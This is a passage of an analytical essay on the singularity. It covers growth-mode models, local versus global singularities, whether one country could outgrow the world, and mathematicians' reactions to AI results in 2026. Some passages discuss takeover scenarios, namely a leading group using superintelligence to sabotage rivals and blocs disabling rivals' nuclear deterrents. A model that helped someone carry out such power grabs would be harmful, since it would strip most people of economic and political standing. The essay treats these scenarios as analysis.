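The forecast's main weakness is that it rests on so few cases. In a comment collected in *All of Brian Holtz's Comments + Replies*, Holtz objected to a similar model because it relied on "just two particular transitions in all of human history". Even if Hanson is right about the lottery, the chance that the next speed-up falls between the last two is only one in three, because each of three draws is equally likely to be the middle one. Counting the step from brains to foraging as a third case raises the chance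 to one in two. In a later version of his abstract, Hanson concludes only that the record "weakly suggests" a new mode within the next century.

### Shalizi's long nineteenth century

The statistician Cosma Shalizi needs no forecast, because he thinks the singularity has already happened. In *The Singularity in Our Past Light-Cone* (2010), a blog post that he introduces as a "semi-crank pet notion", he identifies it with the industrial revolution, or "the long nineteenth century", and says it was over by the close of 1918. He lists what people expect of the coming singularity and ticks off every item:

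1. Technology grows exponentially but so unpredictably that even geniuses cannot extrapolate far ahead.
2. Human life goes through a vast and disorienting change, which extends to ecology, ways of thinking and social organisation.
3. The age-old limits of space and time disappear.
4. People embrace a fusion of humanity and machines.
5. Vast, inhuman systems arise for processing information, communicating and controlling people.
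6. Those systems have an unrelenting drive to expand and draw in more of the world.

The item about space and time is the strongest. In January 1815, British and American troops fought the Battle of New Orleans two weeks after envoys had signed a peace treaty in Europe, because the news was still crossing the Atlantic. From 1866, a telegraph cable could carry such news in minutes. The item about fusion with machines is much less convincing. Shalizi gives no example of it, and mill workers who kept pace with looms all day still left them behind when they went home.

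Shalizi's inhuman systems are the self-regulating market and modern bureaucracy. Both handle more information than any person could. A market price, for example, depends on what many buyers and sellers know. But he concedes that such systems are "not even intelligent, as we experience intelligence". His checklist also leaves out Good's loop of machines designing better machines. Anyone who uses "the singularity" to mean that loop can accept all six items and still expect the singularity in the future.

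Shalizi does not explain why he chose 1918. Hanson's figures put most of the growth in world product after that date, and in his preferred fit the transition to industry did not reach its midpoint until 2020. The two dates are compatible if Shalizi is dating the break with the old way of life and Hanson a change in the growth rate. Shalizi suggests that science fiction still puts the singularity in the future because people begin to understand an age only when it is nearly over.

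DeLong (2013) agrees with him in *As Cosma Shalizi Says, "The Singularity Is in Our Past"*. He argues that before 1800 an economy worked much the same at the end of a century as at the beginning, so historians could treat it as a background to events. Since about 1750, economic change has been fast enough to drive events itself. He divides the period since then into two stages, one up to 1870 that opened up the possibilities and one up to 2010 that set the pattern for later societies. In an introduction to a repost of the essay, he dates the singularity itself from 1776 to 1914. He treats the break as past even though its effects are still spreading. When he wrote, only a tenth of the world's people lived in countries with an average income above $20,000 a year.

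### Farming, industry and tulips

Zimmermann, Hanson and Shalizi each apply the word to different events, but one can ask the same questions about all of them.

| Event | Did growth change pace? | Was the change irreversible? | Could people beforehand have foreseen life after it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farming | Yes, about 250-fold | Yes, for the world as a whole | No |
| Industrial revolution | Yes, at least 60-fold | So far | Only in part |
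| Tulip mania | Only for bulb prices | No | Yes, because little changed |

Nobody who lived through the change to farming could have noticed the new pace of growth. A population that doubles every 909 years grows by about 2% in a generation, so a village of 100 people gains two. By Hanson's figures, there were about four million people when farming began. Farming eventually fed far more people than hunting and gathering could have, so although some groups of farmers later went back to foraging, the world as a whole could not.

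Prediction was much easier before farming, when anyone who expected the next thousand years to resemble the last thousand would usually have been right. The first farmers could foresee a harvest but not the distant consequences of farming. In *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, Yudkowsky describes how farming led to regular trade, trade to records of debt, and those records to writing. The blog post *The next singularity will change everything* (2019) repeats a joke by Pat Mathews about a shaman who foresees a time when everybody can have all the meat, fat and sweet things they want. The chief tells him he has got everything backwards, because the people in his vision think this is a terrible problem and work hard to stay thin.

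Some people did foresee parts of the industrial world. In a book published in 1795, the Marquis de Condorcet expected people to grow much more food on less land and eventually to limit the number of their children. Three years later Thomas Malthus, writing partly against him, argued that population growth would always push most people back towards bare subsistence. Malthus's argument fitted most of history up to then, but Britain was already industrialising when he wrote, and Condorcet turned out to be closer to the truth. Industrialisation is less certain to be irreversible than farming, because it is only about 250 years old. A large enough catastrophe could undo it, though billions of people now depend on industrial fertiliser and transport for their food.

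The tulip mania differs from both. In the winter of 1636–37, the prices of some common bulbs rose more than tenfold within weeks, then collapsed in February. Mackay wrote that the crash damaged Dutch trade for years, but later historians who searched the archives found few people it had ruined. Although nobody could have known the day of the crash in advance, anyone who predicted in 1635 that Dutch life would be much the same in 1640 would have been right.

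If a singularity is a lasting change in the pace of growth, only farming and industry clearly qualify. By Zimmermann's definition, the tulip mania qualifies more easily than farming, because it was abrupt, whereas farming spread over thousands of years. Hanson can call the start of farming sudden because he compares the length of the transition, a few thousand years, with the previous doubling time of 224,000 years.

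### One word for unlike events

In *The Singularity Controversy, Part I* (2016), Amnon Eden asks whether the technological singularity is unique or there have been others. Those who think there have been others disagree on which ones. Writing for the think tank Equitable Growth, DeLong names language, agriculture and writing, with perhaps a fourth under way. Fabius Maximus includes fire and writing, both of which Hanson excludes. In *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, Modis (2025) counts 14 major milestones since people learned to control fire. The latest is AI, which he considers about as important as the Internet. He expects the next around 2050, although he had earlier expected AI to be part of a cluster around 2033. The astrophysicist Eric Chaisson goes back to the Big Bang and considers the coming singularity "neither more nor less significant" than many earlier ones.

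Such lists may also depend heavily on hindsight, as Modis suspected his own milestones did. In *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History*, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber imagines a historian in 1525 who extrapolates from printing, the European arrival in America and the Reformation and concludes that history will converge around 1540.

The word "singularity" also explains very little if it covers farming, industry and tulips, because they had different causes. Farming spread because it fed more people from the same land. Tulip prices rose because buyers expected to resell at a profit, which works only while new buyers keep arriving. Bellina and colleagues also observe that explosive growth in biology, culture and technology comes from distinct mechanisms. Knowing that an event is a singularity in this wide sense therefore does not help to forecast its outcome. Someone who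 compares it with a mania will expect things to return to normal within months, while someone who compares it with farming will expect a permanent change.

Foresight Institute's *Singularity, part 2* proposes a narrower definition, which measures a singularity by the growth rate of the world economy. This gives the disputants something to check, and it excludes the tulip mania and any other change too local to affect the total. Yudkowsky doubts that the economy is the right thing to measure. He argues that a hundredfold increase in the number of people probably did not bring a hundredfold increase in useful thinking, especially before writing and telephones. He considers farming important mainly because it led to inventions like writing.

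Vinge's definition is narrower still, since it requires minds greater than human, and neither farming nor industry produced any. The closest case is the appearance of humans, which Hanson's *Outside View of Singularity* groups with animal brains, farming and industry. Human minds surpassed all earlier ones, so by analogy history contains one singularity in Vinge's sense, though no earlier species could have tried to forecast it. A defender of Shalizi could add markets and bureaucracies, because Vinge allowed that a large network together with its users might become superhumanly intelligent. But the defender would then have to count as minds systems that Shalizi says are not intelligent in our sense.

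Hanson replies to such objections that earlier transitions are "some of the few concrete guides" to what another would be like. He distinguishes an inside view, which imagines in detail how an event will unfold, from an outside view, which looks at the statistics of similar past events. He thinks people rely too much on the inside view and forget how quickly errors build up in a long chain of reasoning. Ege Erdil similarly answered Holtz that any forecast needs some model, since nobody can simply assume that present growth will continue for ever either.

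This reply is right about farming and industry, but it supports only a modest conclusion. Coefficient Giving's *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth* argues that because growth has sped up greatly over history, even people who distrust every detailed model should give some probability to its doing so again. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* finds it unclear whether forecasters should give more weight to that long acceleration or to the lack of acceleration in recent decades. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) concludes that prominent disputes about AI's future are largely disagreements about how to read the history of technology, not about the technology itself.

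How useful the past is for prediction also depends on which singularity we mean. Hanson's next mode needs only machines that work as well as people, so two earlier jumps in the growth of a human-run economy are at least relevant to it. They are much weaker evidence about Vinge's singularity, because no earlier economy contained minds more intelligent than humans.

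## Local singularities in places, groups and fields

The industrial revolution began in Britain in the eighteenth century, and 200 years later large parts of Asia and Africa still depended mainly on farming. Zimmermann argued in a 2015 note that a future singularity would be uneven too. Progress already happens at different speeds in different places, so he expected some zones to get ahead of the rest, like bubbles in a boiling liquid. He added that the speed of light allows distant places to have separate singularities.

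The speed of light can keep a singularity local only over astronomical distances. Suppose people had settled near Proxima Centauri, the nearest star to the Sun, and a runaway on Earth took a year. News of it would take 4.2 years to arrive. The settlers could go through a runaway of their own in the meantime, and neither event could have caused or prevented the other. On Earth, a signal can reach any point in under a tenth of a second. If a singularity stays local to one part of a planet, the cause must be something other than the speed of light, such as secrecy, cost, law or a lack of electricity.

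The comparison with boiling extends beyond unevenness. In a liquid slightly hotter than its boiling point, surface tension collapses bubbles below a critical size, while larger ones keep growing. A small difference in starting size can therefore determine whether a bubble grows or collapses.

### Benford's resistive term

In 1998, in Hanson's discussion of Vinge, the physicist and novelist Gregory Benford argued that most of humanity would not take part in a singularity. Nielsen quoted the comment in full and answered it, singling out its central claim that "every singularity can be made non-singular by a simple resistive term". Benford meant that nothing works perfectly, so glitches and failures of power or support would interrupt any group that tried to pull away from the rest of humanity.

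The simplest way to test this is to subtract a resistance proportional to x from the squared rule:

dx/dt = x² − cx

Suppose a quantity x starts at 1 and grows at the rate x² − cx, where c is the strength of the resistance. Without resistance, x becomes infinite at t = 1. With c = 0.5 this happens at about t = 1.39, and with c = 0.9 at about t = 2.56. With c = 1 the two terms cancel and x stays at 1, and with any larger c it shrinks towards zero. Resistance prevents the singularity only if c is at least as large as the starting value of x, because x² outgrows cx whenever x is larger than c.

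The result therefore depends on the starting value, as it does for bubbles. If c is 1 everywhere, a place that starts at 1.1 reaches infinity at about t = 2.4, while one that starts at 0.9 declines. This kind of resistance supports Benford's conclusion that most people would not take part, but it makes singularities local rather than preventing them altogether.

Resistance that grows faster than x² prevents x from becoming infinite. If dx/dt = x² − x³/1,000 and x starts at 1, it never passes 1,000. But it reaches 500 at about t = 1.005, and without the resistance it would have become infinite at t = 1. The limit would matter little to people living through that 500-fold increase.

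One can always write down a term that removes a singularity, but Benford also claimed that such terms always exist in practice. The Navier–Stokes equations are a counterexample within mathematics, because they already contain a resistive term, viscosity, and OpenAI's proof of blow-up holds for every positive viscosity.

Nielsen's own objections were less technical. He argued that a superintelligence might find ways around the obstacles, and that interruptions might be only temporary. If so, he asked, what would stop the rest of humanity from following? He did take one idea from Benford, that a singularity may have different timescales for an individual and a large group, and that each needs its own argument.

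Benford also thought that people who broke away would still depend on everyone else for physical necessities. Vinge disagreed, because he expected them to build their own infrastructure soon. Benford's view also has an internal difficulty, because he expected an outraged humanity to threaten the breakaway group but also expected most people to be barely aware of it.

### When differences between groups grow

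The answer to Nielsen's question about followers depends partly on how fast advances spread. Sandberg argued in the same year that differences between groups grow if advances build on one another faster than they spread, and shrink if they spread faster. His example of fast spreading was the mobile phone. Swedes nicknamed it the yuppie's teddy bear in the 1980s, when hardly anyone but the rich had one, but by 1998 owning one no longer had any social significance.

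Suppose one group's technology doubles every year and a second group copies each advance three years later. The leader is always three doublings ahead, so its technology stays eight times as good as the second group's.

Now suppose the leader grows hyperbolically, with x = 10/(10 − t), so that x starts at 1 and becomes infinite after ten years. The second group still copies everything three years later.

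| Year | Leader ÷ follower, exponential growth | Leader ÷ follower, hyperbolic growth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 1.3 |
| 5 | 8 | 1.6 |
| 9 | 8 | 4 |
| 9.9 | 8 | 31 |
| 9.99 | 8 | 301 |

The hyperbolic leader has the smaller advantage for the first half of the period. By the tenth year its advantage is infinite, although the follower has never been more than three years behind. The follower's technology is then only about 3.3 times as good as the leader's was at the start. If nothing interferes, the follower reaches its own singularity in year 13, three years after the leader's.

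This result assumes that the copying delay stays fixed, so whether a singularity stays local depends on whether copying speeds up along with invention. To stay only a factor of two behind, the follower would have to copy each advance within a year at year 9 and within about four days at year 9.99. That might be possible if the follower also had machines to do the copying.

In February 1998 Sandberg had put his argument into equations on the Extropians' mailing list:

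dYₙ/dt = kYₙ + l(ΣYᵢ − NmYₙ)

Here Yₙ is the level of group n, N is the number of groups and ΣYᵢ is the sum of their levels. The constant k is the growth rate, l is the rate at which technology spreads, and m is the cost of sharing. The gap between any two groups then grows at the rate k − lmN. If sharing is free, as when someone publishes a result on the internet, m is zero and the gap grows as fast as it would without sharing. Sandberg concluded that helping others would not close the gap unless the leaders also slowed themselves.

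That conclusion holds when the gap between groups is measured as a difference. If it is measured as a ratio, the same equations give nearly the opposite result, because any spreading moves the ratio between two groups steadily towards 1. Suppose two groups start at 10 and 1, each would double yearly on its own, sharing is free and l is 0.05. After ten years they stand at about 19,900 and 10,700. The difference has grown about a thousandfold, but the ratio has fallen from 10 to less than 2. The ratio is usually the better guide to whether one group could dominate the others.

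Hanson replied the next day that economists had studied growth extensively, and that people should adapt standard models "rather than just making up functional forms". The criticism applies to Sandberg's equations, which give every group an equal benefit from the total, no matter how far behind it is. In practice, a village without electricity gains little from a published chip design.

Sandberg thought that differences would probably grow, and that one part of humanity might go through a singularity and leave the rest behind. The rest would still be advancing and might follow later. He called this a "multipart singularity". If technology has a ceiling, the leaders would eventually slow down and the others would catch up. He returned to the idea of an incomplete singularity in October 2000, after lecturing to first-year students. He reported that the prospect of some people going on while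 others stayed behind was among the most effective arguments against the whole idea of the singularity.

### Mathematics, freelance work and chess

AI's abilities differ greatly between fields. In July 2026, AFP's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest* reported that systems from the Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu had achieved perfect scores at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index, which measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. Two other leading models scored about 21%.

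Subtracting 41.3 from 100 would not give a meaningful gap, because the two tests measure different things. A perfect score also doesn't show the limit of the system's ability, because the contest has no harder questions. Still, the contrast is real. A mathematical proof doesn't require a client, video files or taste, and a computer can often check it, so an AI system can practise on millions of problems and learn at once whether it succeeded.

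The slower field may be only a few years behind. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the Remote Labor Index in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%, and the top score rose more than sixteenfold in 13 months. If it keeps rising, freelance work will look more like the second group in the example above than like a field the change has bypassed.

Chess is a better example of a change that stayed in its field. In 2017 DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned the game entirely by playing against itself, and it overtook Stockfish, then one of the strongest programs, after about four hours of training. This loop of self-improvement took one activity far beyond human ability but changed almost nothing else, because being good at chess does not help anyone design medicines or computers. AI research is the field where such a change is least likely to stay local, since better AI can be applied to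 almost every other kind of work.

Different technologies might also lead to different singularities. In *Could more than one singularity happen at the same time?*, Searle (2012) suggested that laws and culture could lead countries to develop different technologies. He thought China might pursue genetic enhancement of intelligence, which is unacceptable in Germany because of its history, while Japan's shortage of workers would favour robots. An early success could reinforce itself and draw effort away from the alternatives. Searle was deeply sceptical of the singularity and offered this as a flight of fancy. Since then, AI has advanced so much faster than genetic enhancement that two such singularities at about the same time look unlikely.

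### Where people use AI

Differences between countries are easier to measure. Microsoft (2026) uses anonymised data from its own products to estimate the share of working-age people who used generative AI in a given period. The figures for the second quarter of 2026 come from a Chinese news report on Microsoft's latest estimates, 凤凰网's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026).

| Period | Global North | Global South | Gap in percentage points | Ratio |
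|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 22.9% | 13.1% | 9.8 | 1.75 |
| Second half of 2025 | 24.7% | 14.1% | 10.6 | 1.75 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% | 12.1 | 1.79 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 28.8% | 16.2% | 12.6 | 1.78 |

The divide Microsoft describes is widening in percentage points, but the ratio between the two shares has hardly changed, as one would expect if the South were following the North's exponential growth after a fixed delay. That delay is more than a year, because the South's latest figure is still well below the North's for early 2025. The pattern cannot last indefinitely, since no share can exceed 100%.

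Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) notes that these estimates are less certain for Russia, Iran and parts of China. They also count a person who asked a chatbot one question the same as a programmer who runs AI agents all day, so they could miss a large difference in how much people gain from AI.

The countries that build AI are not always the ones that use it most. Microsoft ranked the United Arab Emirates first in AI adoption in the first quarter of 2026, at 70.1%, and the United States, home to several leading AI companies, 21st, at 31.3%. *UAE pulls ahead in global ranking on AI adoption* (Jassem, 2026) reports that the Emirates have since extended their lead over second-placed Singapore. Where to look for a local singularity therefore depends on whether the measure is invention, which favors California, or daily use, which favors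 Abu Dhabi.

Real obstacles to AI adoption explain part of the difference. The World Bank's *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not* lists weak electricity supply, connectivity, data, skills, management and institutions among them. About two billion people are still offline (Bika 2026, *2bn still offline as AI era takes off*).

Differences within a country can be just as large. Gibson (2026), in *AI adoption accelerates, but major gaps between businesses and generations*, reports an OECD finding that large firms use AI at more than double the average rate for all firms. Vinge had expected something like this in 1998. He thought geography would matter less and that a "third-world" might end up scattered everywhere, "perhaps even city block by city block".

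This evidence shows that advances still reach people at very different times. That is one of the conditions for a local singularity, but it isn't enough to show that any country or firm is going through one.

### Whether the leader could outgrow everyone else

The main objection to local singularities is that they may not stay local. A group with a large enough lead could outgrow all the others, and the results would affect everyone. Tom Davidson's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, 2025) examines an economic version of this. Under exponential growth, an economy eight times the size of another keeps that ratio if both grow at the same rate. But if AI can do all work, output can buy more machine labour, which produces more output, and growth may become hyperbolic. A larger economy then grows faster than a smaller one. If both follow the same hyperbolic law and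 don't trade, the economy that started at one-eighth the size will have grown by only about 14% when the larger one reaches infinity.

Trade weakens this argument. Countries that trade grow as one bloc, so a country with a quarter of world output, like the United States, could not leave the rest behind by cutting itself off, because the other three quarters would outgrow it. Davidson therefore thinks a country or bloc first needs more than half of world output. He considers that possible, because Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution. If American output rose eightfold relative to everyone else's, from 1:3 to 8:3, the United States would have about 73% of world output.

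A leading country that cut itself off would also hurt its own economy, since no country can make advanced computer chips alone. Davidson imagines output falling everywhere to a third of its previous level, but he thinks a country that expected its economy to double every year might accept that for a short time.

Davidson takes copying more seriously. In September 2024 OpenAI announced o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, and four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model. Davidson thinks the announcement alone, with its graph of performance against computing time, made such systems much easier to reproduce. Most of the world's factories and workers are also outside the United States, so American AI companies would profit from helping, say, German manufacturers build robots in Germany. He tentatively concludes that the leading country could probably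 outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a large, coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading.

In the forum discussion *could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, a commenter objected that a group with the only superintelligence would use a six-month lead to slow its rivals down, by sabotage or political manoeuvring. If the commenter is right, the first singularity could prevent all later ones. Searle had raised a similar possibility, asking whether new forms of intelligence would willingly create their own replacements.

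This disagreement goes back to the 1990s. In May 1998 Dan Clemmensen, another contributor to the mailing list, contrasted two scenarios in a message that Sandberg quoted in his reply. In the "spike", which Clemmensen defended, one person or a few people start a transition that ends within days or weeks with a single superintelligence. In the "swell", which Sandberg preferred, much of the research community or all of society takes part in a transition that lasts perhaps a decade and ends with many superintelligences. Sandberg doubted that any technology would give its first owner unlimited power over everyone else, because competitors and early prototypes would already exist. He cited nuclear weapons, which the United States had first but could not keep to itself.

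Nuclear weapons also limit what economic size can achieve. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told Davidson that the American economy is 15 times the size of Russia's and 1,000 times the size of North Korea's, yet the United States cannot dominate either country. Davidson accepted that he had overlooked this, but replied that a country so far ahead would probably find a way to disable its rivals' weapons. He assumes that the lead would last long enough to build such a defence and that the rivals would do nothing while they could still retaliate.

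Even a successful bloc might not stay together. Davidson imagines 100 people with equal shares of the economy. If 51 of them can form a bloc and outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can do the same to the remaining 25. Repeating this shrinks the winning group to 14, then 8, 5, 3 and finally 2. People who foresaw this might refuse to join the first bloc. Davidson answers that a shared ideology or binding commitments could hold the group together, and that a government could stop part of its own country from breaking away. Another commenter doubted that a government could do this, because much of its power to resist the rich comes from the rest of the population, who might by then be too poor to provide it.

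## Whether each person has a singularity of their own

Davidson's thought experiment shrinks the winning bloc to two people. The AI researcher Alexander Chislenko had already gone one step further in 1998, in his contribution to Hanson's discussion of Vinge, by tying the singularity to the individual. Every prediction, he pointed out, has some observer who estimates chosen quantities for a certain time ahead. He did not set out his argument in steps, but it seems to need four:

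1. A singularity is the point at which an observer's expectations about the future fail.
2. Observers differ in what they know and in their circumstances.
3. So the point differs from one observer to another.
4. For a person's own decisions, the point that matters is that person's own.

Chislenko thought most people had already passed their own singularity. Published forecasts of oil prices or the weather might be fairly accurate, but he thought these figures no longer reflected how civilisation was developing, and that nobody had an adequate model of the things that did. He expected a future with more and cleverer machines to confuse most people about as much as the present does, but thought large research organisations might build better and better models and see further than anyone before them. He therefore preferred the name "Concept Horizon", which implies an observer, many possible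 points of entry and a position that nobody quite reaches.

It is odd to say that the point has "arrived" for people who never understood how technology develops, because they had no expectations about it to lose. The claim works better when applied to their expectations about their own lives. Before industrialization, most children could expect to live much as their parents had, but sometime in the past two centuries that stopped being a safe assumption.

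He also distrusted curves with dates on them. People had watched population until its growth slowed, then energy use, then space travel, then computing, and each time all of history looked like a preparation for whatever was about to peak. He recalled working out with his son when the boy would be as tall as a giraffe if his height kept doubling every five years. (For a boy of 1.25 metres, the answer is about ten years.)

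Chislenko's last point was that rapid change threatens most of the things people identify with. Even an improvement can look like destruction if it leaves nothing recognisable, which he called "death forward". He considered this a subjective problem with a subjective solution, which was to think of oneself as a process rather than a fixed thing. That may relieve distress, but it does little to help someone who has lost a livelihood.

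### Why an exponential curve always looks steep now

Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of *Wired*, gave a different reason for doubting that there is one singularity for everybody. In *The Singularity Is Always Near*, an essay from about 2006 on his blog, The Technium, he argued that anyone who looks back along an exponential curve will see it shoot upwards at the present.

Suppose technology doubles every ten years, and someone charts its history with the vertical axis scaled so that the current level is at the top. The level ten years ago is then halfway up the chart, and the level twenty years ago is a quarter of the way up. If x = 2^(t/10), the level s years before the chart was drawn is 2^(−s/10) of the current level, whatever the date of the chart. Kelly reproduces charts by Philip Winston that show this effect. Each time Winston extends the curve by ten years, the part that had looked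 vertical sinks towards the bottom and a new part looks vertical.

A hyperbola behaves differently, because the ratio of a past level to the current one depends on the date. If x = 1/(D − t), where D is the date of the infinity, and R years remain until D, the level s years ago was R/(R + s) of the current level.

| Years before the chart was drawn | Exponential, drawn at any date | Hyperbola, 100 years before D | Hyperbola, 10 years before D | Hyperbola, 1 year before D |
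|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 10 | 50% | 91% | 50% | 9% |
| 20 | 25% | 83% | 33% | 5% |
| 50 | 3% | 67% | 17% | 2% |

Observers on a hyperbola can also calculate the date of the singularity, D, because the growth rate is 1/R, where R is the number of years remaining. Someone who measures growth of 1% a year calculates that 100 years remain. Ninety years later, a successor measures 10% a year and calculates that ten remain, which gives the same date. Kelly's argument therefore rules out any singularity defined as the steep part of an exponential curve, but not a finite-time singularity.

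Kelly blurs this distinction because he also applies the argument to Kurzweil's chart of milestones. He writes that exponential growth makes a straight line on a log-log graph, but it does so only if the vertical axis alone is logarithmic. Both axes of the milestone chart are logarithmic, and Korotayev found that its pattern is hyperbolic. Kelly claims that if Benjamin Franklin had drawn the same chart in 1800, it would have shown a singularity in 1800. By Korotayev's formula, however, milestones were then coming about 111 years apart, so Franklin would have expected to wait roughly a century for the next. He would have needed a different list, with more events from his recent past, to find a singularity in his own day.

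Even where Kelly is right, he has shown only that the apparent singularity moves with the date on which someone draws the chart. Two people who draw it on the same day get the same curve, so step 3 must depend on some other difference between them.

### A horizon that moves with the traveller

If each person has a singularity of their own, the obvious candidate for what it depends on is knowledge. *The event horizon is near*, an unsigned web post, suggests that Kurzweil's singularity is better described as an event horizon, because the horizon always seems further down to someone falling in. This is only half right as physics, because the person crosses the horizon in a finite time by their own watch, while the blackness they see stays ahead of them.

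The ordinary horizon at sea is a better comparison. Someone whose eyes are 1.7 metres above the water can see about 4.7 km, and rowing towards the horizon brings it no closer. From a cliff 100 metres high, the same person can see about 36 km. Knowledge is like height, so two people in the same place at the same time can have very different horizons.

Wheatley (2022), in *Not a Singularity but an Event Horizon*, combines the two ideas but says the horizon is getting closer. He describes it as the point beyond which you can no longer predict what happens next. He says it is always ahead of you, and where it lies depends on how much attention you pay. He had seen software developers surprised that Google Translate could translate text through a phone's camera, a decade after the technology's first demonstration. But he thinks attention helps only up to a limit. If progress is fast enough, even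 someone who has read everything public about AI by bedtime may be surprised the next morning.

### Mathematicians in 2026

Mathematicians are a good test of step 3, because in 2026 they all faced the same published results and many wrote down what they had expected. In 2025 Adam Mickiewicz University in Poznań announced in *Artificial Intelligence loses to mathematicians!* that mathematicians could rest assured. Bartosz Naskręcki, a number theorist there, had helped write a test that the latest AI models failed. NDTV's *Deeply Impressed* reports that on 5 March 2026 he wrote, "My singularity has just happened… and there is life on the other side". A model had solved a problem that he had curated for about 20 years. It solved the problem in one of ten extra runs, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*.

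Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto changed his mind more gradually. In March 2025 he bet the AI entrepreneur Tamay Besiroglu that by 2030 AI would not be able to write papers as good as the best few of 2025, on its own and at a cost comparable to human experts. He gave odds of three to one, which makes sense only if he thought his chance of losing was below a quarter. Eleven months later he wrote that he now expected to lose, in a statement reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Litt on AI and Math* (2026), and in August he conceded. In an interview, Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI’s math skills*, he explained that he had thought the models lacked skills they would need. He said some of those skills proved easier to acquire than he expected, and the models' extensive knowledge made others unnecessary. His expectation failed even though no AI had yet written the kind of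 paper the bet was about.

For others, the moment came later. The Oxford computer scientist Leslie Ann Goldberg did not predict the change, or believe in it until she saw it herself at the end of July. Goldberg (2026), in *Mathematics and AI*, reports that a single prompt could by then solve some problems that she had tried and failed to solve. That same summer, *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics* (2026), on Schneier on Security, still judged AI models nowhere near as capable as experienced academic mathematicians. It counted Claude's attempt at the Riemann hypothesis, which Alpöge and Claude went on to prove in November, among the results that showed both the models' abilities and their limits.

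When Orr Shalit of the Technion in Israel hears that AI has given mathematicians an existential crisis, he is tempted to reply that he had his own decades ago (Shalit (2026), in *What's not new*). He says that hardly anyone reads a typical pure mathematician's work, that other people have always been able to prove a theorem first, and that a language model could replace him but "so could a human". He finished the essay some days before it appeared on 8 September, the day of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes announcement.

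These reactions support step 3. They also show that people with the same information can disagree about whether an expectation has failed, because they expected different things of mathematics. In 2014 Jordan Ellenberg predicted that if machines took over much of what counts as research, mathematicians would reclassify it as "computation" and carry on (quoted in Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*). On that view, the horizon recedes because mathematicians redefine their work. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, similarly define a proof as something that people can share and that gives them insight. The Riemann proof consists of 17 million lines of computer-checked code that nobody has read through, and McBurnett (2026), in *After the heroes*, quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying that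 "we don't even know why the theorem is true". People who valued proofs for the understanding they bring need not say that AI has overtaken mathematics. But the hypothesis has still been proved, so anyone who had planned to be the first to prove it no longer can.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson asks whether his younger self, shown the news of September 2026, would have agreed that it looked like the start of a singularity. He answers yes, and in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, Aaronson (2026) concludes that the singularity has already started but is "wildly unevenly distributed". He still unloads the dishwasher, but he doesn't expect ever again to prove a theorem because somebody needs him to. In an older post, *The Singularity Is Far*, he had written that superintelligent AI might exist in a century but was less likely than enthusiasts supposed. His test depends on an observer,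 as Chislenko's does, but the observer is fixed, so later changes in what people find impressive cannot affect the result.

The same testimony counts against another of Kelly's claims, that people inside such a transition cannot perceive it. He imagines a caveman telling his friends that they are all talking, and the friends asking what he means. Many mathematicians noticed their transition within months. Kelly could answer that they have noticed only the speed, which he expects to hide a deeper change in the rules, but nobody could check that until much later. The narrator of *A Letter From 2029*, a fictional account published by the mathematics department at Washington University in St. Louis, finds that the pace does not feel fast from the inside, "and then suddenly it does". That may be closer to the experience than Kelly's account.

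### Whether every surprise counts

If a singularity is any point where expectations fail, step 1 is far too broad. A missed train would count, and so would a serious illness or a lottery win, which have nothing to do with technology.

One could require that much of a person's planning depended on the expectation, and that no small correction will repair it. Naskręcki's experience barely meets this standard, although he is the one who used the word. He wrote that he had felt the result coming for weeks, and that he was working at a completely new level with the tool it had given him. That sounds more like a career milestone than a failure of foresight. Goldberg's experience fits better, since she now thinks mathematicians have to rethink their fundamental purpose. But a bereavement or a forced emigration would fit as well, so "singularity" adds little to older words such as "upheaval".

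Some personal losses don't involve prediction. Willison (2026) quotes someone who spent thousands of hours over 24 years on Barnette's conjecture, which says that on certain solids one can always walk along the edges and visit every corner exactly once. This person felt sad "in a far-off way" on hearing that it had apparently been proved. Anyone working on a conjecture knows that somebody else may settle it. The sadness came from the end of something enjoyable, which is Chislenko's problem of identity rather than a problem of foresight.

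Step 1 also does not distinguish a failed expectation from a prediction horizon. A person who confidently but wrongly expects her career to continue learns of her mistake only afterwards, whereas a person who knows that she cannot see past next year can take her ignorance into account now. The mathematician Matt Baker was in roughly the second position in September. He had been about to write about AI when news came of a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and again a week later when the Navier–Stokes result appeared. In *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics*, Baker (2026) wonders what next week's breakthrough will be. Only a known horizon can guide decisions, so the personal reading is more useful if step 1 refers to horizons and not to surprises.

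### Whether a shared event would bring the horizons together

Differences between observers might also vanish if the change were large enough, depending on the kind of growth. Suppose a layman can make useful forecasts across one doubling of technology and an expert across five. If technology doubles every ten years, their horizons stay 10 and 50 years away, and the gap remains 40 years.

On a hyperbolic curve with ten years left, one doubling takes 5 years and five take 9.7 years. With one year left, one takes 6 months and five take 11.6 months. The expert's advantage falls from almost five years to less than six months, and both horizons approach the same date. So Chislenko's many points of entry would merge into one if growth were heading for a finite-time singularity, but would stay apart under exponential growth. The shrinking advantage agrees with Wheatley's remark that attention helps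 less as the pace rises.

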